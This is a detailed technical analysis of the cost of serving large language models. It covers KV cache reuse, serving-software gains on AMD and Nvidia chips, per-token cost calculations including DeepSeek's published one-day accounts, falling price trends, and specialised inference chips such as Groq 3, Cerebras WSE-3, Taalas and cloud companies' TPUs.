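The cache hit rate is the share of input tokens that the engine finds in the KV cache from earlier calls and so does not process again. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 95% on an 88,000-token request can halve the work of prefill, because it cuts the number of tokens left to process from 8,800 to 4,400.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues measured a 91% cache hit rate in HBM on a server with eight B300s running 384 sessions, and 73% on one with eight B200s running 196. Both servers also kept copies of the cache in the ordinary memory beside their CPUs, where the B300 server found another 1.4% of the tokens and the B200 server nearly 20%. Both found about 92 or 93% in total, so they had about the same share of input left to process, but the B200 server had to fetch more of the cache from slower memory.

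Quilici and colleagues attribute the difference to HBM capacity, since the B300 server had room for about 43 million cached tokens and the B200 server for 22 million. But the B200 server also handled half as many sessions, so both had room for about 112,000 tokens per session. Uneven session lengths may explain the rest of the difference. Each GPU in this set-up keeps its own cache, and a B200 had room for about 2.75 million tokens, so a few sessions of close to a million tokens could fill it and push out the other sessions' tokens.

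Moving caches to ordinary memory helps when reloading them is faster than recalculating them. On AMD hardware, an engine took about 0.32 seconds to reload 32,000 tokens and 2.5 seconds to process them again. For DeepSeek V4, vLLM's version of the method raised output throughput by 82% once the caches no longer fitted into HBM. The ordinary memory should be 1.5 to 3 times as large as the HBM space for caches, because it also holds a copy of everything in HBM. On the older H200, which has less HBM, heavy use of the method made answers unacceptably slow. AMD's chips gained less because AMD's software lacked an important function for bundling transfers.

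A cache is useful only if the next request reaches the chip that holds it. Reuse falls sharply if a router sends the turns of one conversation to different machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. In one test with MiniMax's M3 model, four GB200s with separate caches found only 28.8% of the input tokens in their caches, although 96% had appeared before. They therefore processed about 18 times as much input as necessary. In a similar test, the same four GPUs produced 40% fewer tokens than in a simpler set-up without separate caches.

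AMD's ATOM discarded nine out of ten cache matches when running DeepSeek V4 and recalculated the whole text. Some of the model's layers look only at the most recent tokens, and ATOM had deleted their part of the cache, so it did not use the rest. Keeping a few of these small parts raised the cache hit rate from 5.6% to 96.45%.

Errors in this kind of software can also make a model's answers worse without anyone noticing, and a benchmark that measures only speed would not detect them. SGLang once loaded cached data into the wrong places when prefill and decode ran on differently arranged chips. In a test with 127,500 tokens of shared text, the model found 2 of 128 hidden facts before the error was fixed and all 128 afterwards.

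### Delays outside the model

Long histories also slow down the software around the model. Before an engine can use the cache, it must split the text into tokens, and a simple engine repeats this for the whole history at every turn. TensorRT-LLM's developers changed their engine to process only the new text and a short overlap, which cut the average preparation time from 185 to 11 milliseconds.

In another case, SGLang had been preparing a new GPU program for almost every input length. Replacing these with one program that accepts any length raised output throughput by 27% at 384 sessions. Removing a logging bottleneck in Dynamo, Nvidia's router, increased its capacity from 932 to 1,133 requests per second. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 such changes that developers made to serving software using AgentX as their benchmark. Agent work has created new ways to waste chip time as well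 as save it, since tests with short, unrelated questions would have missed most of these delays.

### The same chip with newer software

Serving software improves fastest just after a model's release. SemiAnalysis tracked AMD's MI355X through several such periods in *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* and *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), by engineers from AMD and a partner, describes another, and PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* covers an Nvidia chip. Patel and colleagues provide a comparison with mature software.

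| Chip and model | Period | Change in throughput per chip | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 days | × 110.5 | Barely working, 20 tokens per second |
| MI355X, Qwen3.5 | 3 months | Up to × 19 | Four days after the model's release |
| MI355X, Kimi K2.5 | 25 days | × 7.7 at the peak | A fault in the attention software |
| MI355X, MiniMax M3 | Until September 2026 | × 3.1 | First working version |
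| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | × 5, or × 2.1 to 2.6 like for like | First version, without drafting |
| H200, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months to February 2026 | None | Mature software |

The factor of 110.5 is correct but nearly useless as a guide to what software can recover, because the original setup was too slow to sell as a service. Each user received 2.4 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer took seven minutes. Even the improved version delivered only 9.4 tokens per second to each user, which is fast enough when nobody is waiting for the answer but far too slow for a chat.

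The GB300 result is more informative because the first version already worked well. At about 50 tokens per second for each user, throughput rose from 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per chip. But the developers compared a version without speculative decoding to a later one with it, even though SGLang had supported speculative decoding from the first day. When both versions used the same method, throughput rose by a factor of 2.1 at 40 tokens per second per user and 2.6 at 80. PyTorch attributes the improvement to many separate changes. More accurate memory accounting made room for larger batches, combined GPU programs avoided unnecessary data traffic, and parts of the calculation moved from 8 to 4 bits. Correcting a numerical error raised the share of draft tokens that the main model accepted from 0.57 to 0.70.

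On the H200, by contrast, four months of software updates did not change DeepSeek-R1's throughput. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia's software for this chip had been good from the beginning and was already close to the theoretical limit. That limit is for a single server, so spreading the model over more chips could still raise output.

Chip rankings can change just as fast. In August 2026, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 with vLLM on performance per dollar for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Within a week, an update to vLLM put the B200 ahead, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. A benchmark result therefore applies only to a chip running a particular version of its software.

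### How the gains combine

Multiplying the published factors would greatly overstate the combined gain. Suppose a batch needs 900 milliseconds of memory traffic and 400 of arithmetic, and the chip does both at the same time, so the batch takes 900 milliseconds. If speculative decoding cuts the memory traffic to 300, arithmetic becomes the limit at 400 and throughput rises by a factor of 2.25. Suppose also that spreading the experts more widely halves the memory traffic. That would double throughput by itself, but after speculative decoding it adds nothing, because the batch still needs 400 milliseconds of arithmetic.

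If cached prefixes then halve the arithmetic to 200 milliseconds, throughput doubles again, to 4.5 times the original level. Without the other changes, caching would not have helped, since the batch would still have spent 900 milliseconds on memory traffic. The measured benefit of each method thus depends on the order in which engineers introduce them, and a method that fails in one test may be valuable a month later. The MiniMax M3 engineers at vLLM also describe a bottleneck that keeps moving.

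Some methods, such as chunked prefill and speculative decoding, use the same arithmetic units that decode leaves idle, so capacity used by one is unavailable to the other. Anything that makes room for larger batches, such as 4-bit weights, also reduces the benefit of speculative decoding. Patel and colleagues observed smaller gains from multi-token prediction at large batch sizes.

Software can also fail to combine methods that should work together. On the MI355X in early 2026, 4-bit numbers worked reasonably well on a single server, and separate prefill and decode chips worked well with 8-bit numbers. At higher speeds, combining 4-bit numbers with separate chips was slower than using a single server, although SemiAnalysis and AMD had both calculated that it should be faster. Nvidia had a similar problem with Kimi K3, which is too large for one B200 server. vLLM could not use speculative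 decoding with one of the main ways of dividing the model among several servers. Quilici and colleagues report that the MI355X was far ahead of the B200 until vLLM's developers fixed this.

### What the large developers already use

According to Patel and colleagues, all the leading AI labs already use 4-bit numbers, run prefill and decode on separate chips, and spread experts across many chips. Epoch AI thinks it likely that most large providers also use speculative decoding. Anthropic evidently reuses cached prefixes, since it keeps a customer's cache for five minutes by default. The labs have not published their full set-ups, so the claims about 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding rest on outsiders' knowledge of the industry. These claims are plausible because the methods are public and a lab that didn't use them would need several times as many chips.

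If these accounts are right, the largest throughput gains are no longer available to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies also avoid much of the initial difficulty of serving open models, because a lab can prepare its own engine for months before a model's release, while SGLang's developers may have to support a new model on the day it is released.

Large labs can still gain from smaller improvements, which compound if they relieve different bottlenecks. Ten changes of 8% each would raise throughput by a factor of 2.2. New chips and new model designs also create new room for optimisation. Doubling the GB300's output on DeepSeek V4 Pro took about two months of work, and a lab that installs a new kind of chip will probably go through a similar period, though from a better starting point.

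AI may shorten that period. Shan and colleagues report that after Google's TPUv7 beat Nvidia's GB300 on AgentX with one model, Nvidia assigned engineers and groups of AI agents to improve its software at night and on weekends. The company's first new submission still fell short, but Shan and colleagues expect that enough agents could give Nvidia a slight lead when the GB300 uses 4-bit numbers and the TPU uses 8-bit ones.

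Companies that run open models on their own servers have more to gain. If they use a general-purpose set-up without drafting, prefix reuse or suitable routing, a newer engine could increase their throughput several-fold, provided they have enough requests to use the extra capacity.

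## How do utilisation and chip prices set the cost of a token?

Faster serving software makes tokens cheaper only if customers want the extra ones, because a chip costs nearly as much per hour when it is idle as when it is working. The cost of a token depends on three quantities:

cost per token = hourly total cost of ownership ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × share of full load)

Total cost of ownership is the full cost of buying and running hardware over its life, including power, building, network and staff. A company that rents its chips can use the rent instead. Full load is the most output the chips can produce while delivering text as fast as customers expect. The share of full load is the fraction of that output that customers request. This share can be much lower than the share of time the chips are busy, because chips running half-empty batches still count as busy.

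### A worked example

Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 produces 400,000 output tokens per second, or 1.44 billion an hour, when each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the rack costs $216 an hour, so a million output tokens cost $0.15 at full load. This cost includes processing eight input tokens for every output token. It rises to $0.30 at half load and to $3 at 5%, the average utilisation that Cast AI found among its customers.

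With 128,000 input tokens per request, throughput is about 40 times lower and the cost at full load rises to $6 per million output tokens. Most of the increase comes from processing more input. Each million output tokens now comes with 128 million input tokens instead of 8 million, so the cost per million tokens, counting both input and output, rises less than threefold, from 1.7 to 4.7 cents.

A rent of $3 an hour was low for this kind of chip in late 2026. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks cloud providers' offers, listed the GB200 at $6.22 an hour in September. The table shows the cost per million output tokens at both rents.

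| Share of full load | $3 rent, 8,000 input tokens | $3 rent, 128,000 input tokens | $6.22 rent, 8,000 input tokens | $6.22 rent, 128,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.15 | $6 | $0.31 | $12 |
| 50% | $0.30 | $12 | $0.62 | $25 |
| 5% | $3.00 | $120 | $6.22 | $249 |

All of these costs assume Epoch AI's best-case throughput. SemiAnalysis measured the throughput of a similar model when each user receives 50 tokens per second. At that throughput, with a rent of $3 and full load, a million output tokens cost $0.57. If each user receives 99 tokens per second, the cost rises to almost $5.

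### Cheaper chips or fuller chips

Suppose chips account for 60% of an owner's total cost. Halving their price then cuts the cost of a token by 30%, while doubling the load cuts it by half, or slightly less because working chips use more electricity than idle ones. Free chips would save 60%, and an operator at 40% load could save about as much by filling its machines. An operator already at 80% load can save at most 20% that way, so it would save more if chip prices halved. For a company that rents its chips, halving the rent halves the cost of a token at any load.

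Software that doubles throughput halves the cost per token only if the operator sells twice as many tokens, gives up half of its chips or uses that half for other work.

An owner's hourly cost can be far below the market rent of $6.22. Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar relative to an H100, which are based on its chip sales data, imply a price of about $37,000 for a GB200, or $0.85 an hour over five years of continuous operation. If the chip is 60% of the total cost, the full cost is about $1.40 an hour before interest, and a million output tokens in the 8,000-token example cost $0.07 at full load. If the chip is only 40% of the total, the full cost is about $2.10 an hour. But an owner who could rent the chips out at $6.22 gives up that income by using them, so the market rent is still the right cost for deciding whether to serve a model or lease out the machines.

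The cost of an additional token is even lower when chips would otherwise be idle. The owner has already paid for the hardware and the building, so serving one more request at night costs little more than the electricity. This makes it worthwhile to sell tokens at a discount in quiet hours, as DeepSeek did in early 2025.

### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have published enough figures to test the formula. It disclosed the machines, tokens and costs behind its V3 and R1 models for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of its statement, gives an average of 226.75 servers in use and a peak of 278. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day.

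The models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces more of the statement. DeepSeek runs prefill (reading) and decode (writing) on separate servers and gave an average speed for each, so their costs can be calculated separately. The first two rows of the table are DeepSeek's figures, and the others are calculated from them, the assumed rent and DeepSeek's price list.

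| | Input (prefill) | Output (decode) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 608 billion | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second per server | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Servers needed on average | 95.5 | 131.4 |
| Cost for the day | $36,700 | $50,500 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.06 | $0.30 |
| Revenue at R1 prices | $194,200 | $367,900 |

The two kinds of server add up to 226.9, almost exactly the 226.75 that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek probably calculated the average speeds from the same totals, so the match shows that its figures are consistent but isn't independent evidence of how fast the servers were. A million output tokens cost DeepSeek $0.52, of which $0.30 was for decode and $0.22 was for reading the 3.6 input tokens that accompanied each output token. Of those input tokens, 56.3% came from a cache, which reduced the cost of reading.

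Two months later, other engineers came close to these speeds with public software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a run of SGLang on 96 H100s in which each server generated 22,300 tokens per second, at a stated cost of $0.20 per million output tokens. That cost works out to $2 per GPU-hour for the decode servers alone, so it should be compared with DeepSeek's $0.30 for decode. The difference is plausible because the LMSYS test used inputs of 2,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's servers read an average of 4,989 cached tokens for each token they generated and served real customers whose demand varied.

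DeepSeek also saved money by moving servers to research and training at night. If it had kept all 278 servers running for customers around the clock, the day would have cost $106,752, or $0.64 per million output tokens instead of $0.52. The accounts exclude the hours the servers spent on research, so the saving depends on DeepSeek having useful research for them to do.

DeepSeek then calculated that it would have earned $562,027, a profit of 545% on the cost, if every customer had paid R1's prices. Those were $2.19 per million output tokens, $0.55 per million new input tokens and $0.14 per million input tokens from the cache. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reported that DeepSeek called its actual revenue "substantially lower". Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists three reasons: V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app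 were free, and customers received discounts at night.

The cost was also incomplete, since it covered only GPU rent and excluded salaries, research and model training. DeepSeek needed about 15% of the theoretical revenue to pay that rent. It may well have earned this much, but the accounts don't show whether it did, or whether the company made a profit.

### Why prices and costs can move apart

A customer's price can include profits for several companies, starting with the chip maker. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of this advantage comes from how Epoch AI counts costs: it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. An outside buyer of TPUs would probably pay more than Google does.

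The companies that rent out chips add their own profit, which grew during 2026 as chips became scarce. Amazon's cloud division raised the price of some GPU reservations by about 15% in January. By spring, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for an order of 64 (*The Great GPU Shortage*). Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September, and some tenants were subletting parts of their clusters.

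Older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, but in November Nvidia said that customers were renewing leases on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price (Eastmoney, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 2026). Rents for the newer B200 also rose in the three months to early December, from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in an index by the company Ornn and from $5.52 to $6.62 in SemiAnalysis' index (Сизов, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, 2026).

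At these rents, a cloud company earns back the price of a chip in about nine months, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). The estimate is reasonable, since a GB200 rented continuously at $6.22 an hour would bring in about $41,000 in that time, slightly more than its implied purchase price. The owner must also pay for electricity, interest and the rest of the server, and rents may fall before the chip wears out. Even so, a chip that lasts five years can earn much more than it costs, so a large part of the rent reflects scarcity.

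There is no single market rent for a chip. In mid-October, the hourly rent for an H100 was $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 in the median advertisement, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). GPUTable listed the B200 at $3.06, about a third of Ornn's later figure, and the GB300 at $4.31, less than the older GB200. The lowest offers probably include capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. The choice of rent alone can therefore change a calculated token cost by a factor of three.

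Some reports from late 2026 point to weaker demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers saw start-ups quietly trying to get rid of rented capacity. But Сизов reports that Ornn recorded only a one-off dip when new rules restricted remote access for Chinese customers. Start-ups with unneeded contracts may be offering private discounts while the published indices still rise. Rents should fall if such discounts become common.

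Token prices fell while chip rents rose. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips concludes that the industry is "underwater", meaning that AI costs more to produce than customers pay for it, and that the gap is growing. The two trends alone don't establish this. If rent rises by 40% and better software doubles each chip's output, the cost per token falls by 30%. Developers that own their chips or signed long contracts before the increase also don't pay the current rent. Whether a developer loses money on each token depends on its throughput and load, which the large companies keep secret.

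Kimi K2.6 shows how hard it is to infer profit from price. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens and the input that goes with them, or $12 per million output tokens. The calculation probably assumes 25 input tokens for each output token. Epoch AI's best-case throughput for such requests is about 120,000 output tokens per second per rack. At full load and a rent of $6.22 per chip-hour, a million output tokens would then cost the provider about $1, a twelfth of the price. If the provider gets a quarter of that throughput, as SemiAnalysis' benchmark suggests for shorter requests, and runs at half load, it spends about $8 on chips, which is most of the price.

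### Why a given ability gets cheaper so fast

Customers want a correct answer or a finished program, and a newer model may produce it with fewer or cheaper tokens. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) therefore measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, this cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. It fell 7- to 10-fold per year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

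Some costs fell much faster. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). The cost fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold per year.

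Such speed is typical of an ability that has just become available. The cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token, and found that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of profits, they looked separately at open-weight models. Any provider can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices,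 they attributed a factor of about 3 per year to algorithmic progress, which includes smaller models that match larger ones and better ways of serving models.

Epoch AI finds that hardware's peak arithmetic performance per dollar has grown 49% per year since 2023 (range 36 to 66%). Combining this with the estimate for algorithms gives a rough breakdown of the 13-fold fall.

| Cause | Factor per year |
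|---|---|
| More arithmetic per dollar of chips | 1.5 |
| Smaller models and better serving | about 3 |
| Falling profit margins and everything else | about 2.9 |
| Together | 13 |

The last factor is what remains after dividing 13 by the other two. Some of it must be an artefact of combining studies that cover different periods and benchmarks. Dividing the 5- to 10-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured by the same two factors leaves only 1.1 to 2.2. Algorithms may also have improved faster in 2026 than before. A reader objects in a comment under Roodman and Bye's article that investors let AI companies sell below cost. If so, prices have fallen further than costs.

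The hardware figure is based on peak arithmetic, although decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth. This makes little difference for the GB200, which per dollar offers about 1.7 times the H100's bandwidth and 1.76 times its arithmetic. A bigger problem is that the figure uses purchase prices, while companies that rented chips in 2026 may have gained nothing from better hardware. A B200 has about 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100, but its rent in early December was 2.4 to 3.3 times the H100's transaction price in October.

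The factor of 3 is harder to divide between smaller models and better serving. An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues distinguishes methods that reduce the number of active weights from methods that make each weight cheaper to run. The first group includes mixtures of experts and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. The second includes speculative decoding and better use of the KV cache. For high-quality models, the cost per weight had fallen relatively little, so most of the saving seems to have come from models with fewer active weights.

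The price comparison supports this reading because it used mid-2025 prices for both old and new open models, when providers ran all of them on current hardware and could use current serving engines. Newer models of equal quality were still cheaper, by a factor of roughly 3 to 12 for each year between releases, depending on the statistical method. General software improvements cannot explain that difference, because they also make the old models cheaper to run. The estimates are too imprecise to isolate the effect of better serving, but it probably accounts for a small share of the price decline over several years. It can account for most of the decline in the first few months after a new chip or model arrives, as it did with SGLang on the GB300.

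Although a given level of ability has become cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. A company that is satisfied with last year's performance can cut its bill sharply by switching to a newer, smaller model, but one that always wants the strongest model has to pay for more computing with each new release.

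## How do specialised inference chips work, and what do they give up?

A company that runs large models for millions of users can also try to lower its costs with chips made for that job. A GPU has to train models, run them and do scientific calculations. A specialised inference chip gives up some of this flexibility and puts the space, power or money into something that matters more when a model writes text. Because memory limits decode, most of these designs start by changing the memory. A simple way to compare them is the time a chip takes to read everything it stores:

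full read time = memory capacity ÷ memory bandwidth

For a GB200, this is about 23 milliseconds. Its successor, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads 19.2 terabytes per second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Rubin therefore needs 15 milliseconds. Nvidia had promised 22 terabytes per second and lowered the figure without an announcement. Schilling's *Für Vera Rubin* also reports the reduction.

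A chip that can read its entire memory in a short time can generate tokens very quickly, but it holds little data. A chip that takes longer has room for large models and many users' KV caches, but it generates tokens slowly if it must read all of that data for each one.

### Keeping the weights on the processor

SRAM sits on the processor die, where the arithmetic units can reach it almost at once, but it takes up far more space per byte than HBM. Two start-ups, Groq and Cerebras, built chips that keep a model's weights in SRAM. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired several of its key people in a $20 billion deal. Nvidia presented the Groq 3 in March 2026, and 3DTested (2026) describes it as the first chip to result from that deal.

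Each Groq 3 has 500 megabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia. Its full read time is 3.3 microseconds, about 4,500 times shorter than Rubin's, because its bandwidth is eight times as high and its capacity is 576 times smaller.

Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it needs 1,000 of these Groq chips. Nvidia sells them in racks of 256, with 128 gigabytes of SRAM per rack. Four racks would hold the weights and leave 12 gigabytes for KV caches, enough for about 43 users by Epoch AI's figures for requests with 8,000 input tokens. A fifth rack would raise that to about 500 users. Two Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights and the caches of about 270 users, but would generate text much more slowly.

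SemiAnalysis identifies the same weakness in SRAM machines generally. The weights soon fill the memory, leaving little space for the caches of a large batch, so total throughput stays low. Ma and Patterson note that both Groq and Cerebras eventually had to add external memory because language models had outgrown their SRAM. Nvidia's Groq rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory, but a model that fetched its weights from there at every step would lose most of the speed that SRAM provides.

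Cerebras needs fewer chips because it makes each one from almost an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of processors. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of about 21,000 terabytes per second. Twelve of them could hold a 500-gigabyte model, compared with 1,000 smaller chips, but the twelve contain as much silicon as about 680 H100 processors. 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026) reports that Cerebras chips run OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode, with a promised speed of 750 tokens per second, and that AMD plans to combine its own racks with Cerebras chips.

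### What limits a chip that reads this fast

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested a Groq 3 rack running Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the rack generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 input tokens. At this speed, a 5,000-token answer takes about 1.5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second.

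The rack spent about 0.29 milliseconds on each token. If all 256 chips work on every layer together, they can read their entire SRAM in about 1% of that time. Memory bandwidth is therefore practically no longer the limit, and most of the remaining time must go to arithmetic and to communication between the chips.

Nvidia's engineers put much of their effort into the network between chips. Before a chip in an ordinary cluster can send data to another, the two must set up a connection and resolve conflicts with other transfers. The Groq 3 handles data in pieces of 320 bytes, and one of its links can carry a piece in about 23 nanoseconds. If setup took even one microsecond, it would take more than forty times as long as the transfer itself.

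The Groq 3 avoids this delay because its compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chips, plans every calculation and transfer before the model starts, including the clock cycle in which data will reach each chip. A chip can also send the first finished piece of a result while it is still calculating the rest. Both features address the network delays in Erdil's formula, which limit how many chips can usefully share a model.

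The Groq 3 also has much less arithmetic capacity than a GPU. Nvidia's technical description gives 9.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for a group of eight chips, or 1.2 quadrillion each. That is 8 operations for each byte the chip can read from memory, compared with 1,250 for the GB200 at 4 bits. By Erdil's formula, a batch of four users is enough to balance arithmetic and memory if the model uses all its weights for every token. A Groq 3 could therefore reach a high MFU with very few users, but mainly because it has so little arithmetic capacity to use. Rubin performs 33.3 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Even if its 8-bit rate is only half that, it is about 14 times the Groq 3's.

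In its report on the Gemma test, Nvidia does not say how many users the rack served at once. If there was only one, the rack's 256 chips produced about 13 tokens per second per chip. The test shows how quickly one user can get an answer, but not what a token costs. Gemma also fits easily into a single rack, since its weights take up only about half the SRAM even at 16 bits.

### Circuits for one kind of model, or for one model

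A GPU uses part of its space and power to fetch and schedule instructions, because it has to run programs that its designers never saw. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that can run only transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Sohu replaces much of the control circuitry with more circuits for matrix arithmetic. This should help most in prefill and with large batches, where arithmetic limits speed. It can help only a little in small-batch decode, because Sohu, like a GPU, has to fetch the weights from HBM.

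Another start-up, Taalas, builds the weights of one model into the chip's wiring, so the chip never has to fetch them. Its first product, presented in February 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. Taalas says it generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. The KV cache still needs ordinary memory. At 8 billion weights per chip, a trillion-weight model would need 125 chips, each with different wiring.

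The buyer of a hard-wired chip cannot replace its model when a better one appears. Suppose the chip cuts the cost per token to a tenth when its model is released. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of about three per year, newer models on ordinary chips would match that cost after about two years. If manufacturing and installation take one of those years, the owner has only one year left to earn back the money. The chip could still be worthwhile for a task such as simple translation, where customers are satisfied with the old model and want it fast, but it is unattractive to a lab that replaces its main model several times a year.

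### Chips from cloud companies and AI labs

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design chips for their own data centres. They know what they will run and can write the software for it, so they can leave out features that Nvidia must offer to thousands of different customers. Patel and Singh consider such chips the best choice for large, stable workloads and GPUs the better default for everything else. They report that Google released Ironwood, its seventh TPU generation, in November 2025 and that deliveries of Amazon's Trainium3 began in December 2025.

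The table compares these chips with the SRAM designs and Rubin, using the makers' specifications and the revised bandwidth for Rubin. The number of chips is the minimum needed to hold 500 gigabytes of weights, with no memory set aside for users' data.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Full read time | Chips for 500 GB | Main use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 | 0.003 ms | 1,000 | Very fast decode | In full production since August 2026 |
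| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 | 0.002 ms | 12 | Very fast decode, some training | In commercial use |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM | 19.2 | 15 ms | 2 | Training and inference | First racks delivered in 2026 |
| Google Ironwood | 192 GB HBM | 7.4 | 26 ms | 3 | Training and inference | Released November 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB HBM | 4.9 | 29 ms | 4 | Training and inference | Shipping since December 2025 |
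| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 GB HBM | 7 | 31 ms | 3 | Inference | Introduced January 2026 |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB HBM | 8.6 | 33 ms | 2 | Inference | Announced April 2026 |

The SRAM chips' full read times are thousands of times shorter than those of the HBM chips, which all fall between 15 and 33 milliseconds. The cloud companies' chips therefore have the same basic limit in decode as Nvidia's GPUs and should generate text at broadly similar speeds. If they produce cheaper tokens, the reason must be a lower price, a better network or a closer fit with their owners' software.

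Meta first built its MTIA chip to rank posts and advertisements, and the design reflects that purpose. The 2024 version has 128 gigabytes of cheap, low-power memory with only about 0.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, plus 256 megabytes of SRAM for data it needs often. If a language model filled the main memory, each decode step would take more than half a second. In 2026, Meta announced new versions with HBM, mainly for generative AI.

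In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom presented their plan for a custom chip but gave no specifications. They aimed to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029.

Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. This was true of products on the market, although Nvidia had already announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill. In April, Google weakened the claim by splitting its eighth TPU generation into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The 8i can probably run other neural networks too, so the claim may still hold if "solely" is taken literally. But Google no longer treats inference chips as smaller versions of training chips, a practice Ma and Patterson had criticised.

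### One chip for reading, another for writing

When operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of identical chips, the prefill chips have excess memory bandwidth and the decode chips have excess arithmetic capacity.

Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *SPAD*, designed separate chips for prefill and decode, starting from an H100, and tested both in simulations. Cutting the H100's memory bandwidth by 40% made prefill only 17% slower, and removing half of its processing cores made decode only 22% slower. They therefore gave the prefill chip nearly twice the matrix arithmetic capacity and replaced its HBM with GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in gaming graphics cards. The decode chip kept the HBM but lost almost half of its arithmetic capacity.

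| | Prefill chip | Decode chip | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (quadrillion) | 1.92 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Memory | 64 GB GDDR7 | 80 GB HBM3 | 80 GB HBM3 |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Manufacturing cost of processor and memory | $493 | $907 | $1,035 |
| Maximum power | 596 W | 507 W | 700 W |
| Prefill speed | 1.08 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Decode speed | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |

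The prefill chip costs less than half as much as the H100, mostly because of its cheaper memory. The decode chip costs only 12% less because decode needs all of the H100's HBM, which accounts for $720 of its $1,035 cost. Removing arithmetic hardware from a decode chip therefore saves more power than money. If HBM costs $12 per gigabyte instead of the assumed $9, the decode chip's saving falls to 10%, while the prefill chip's rises from 52% to 61%.

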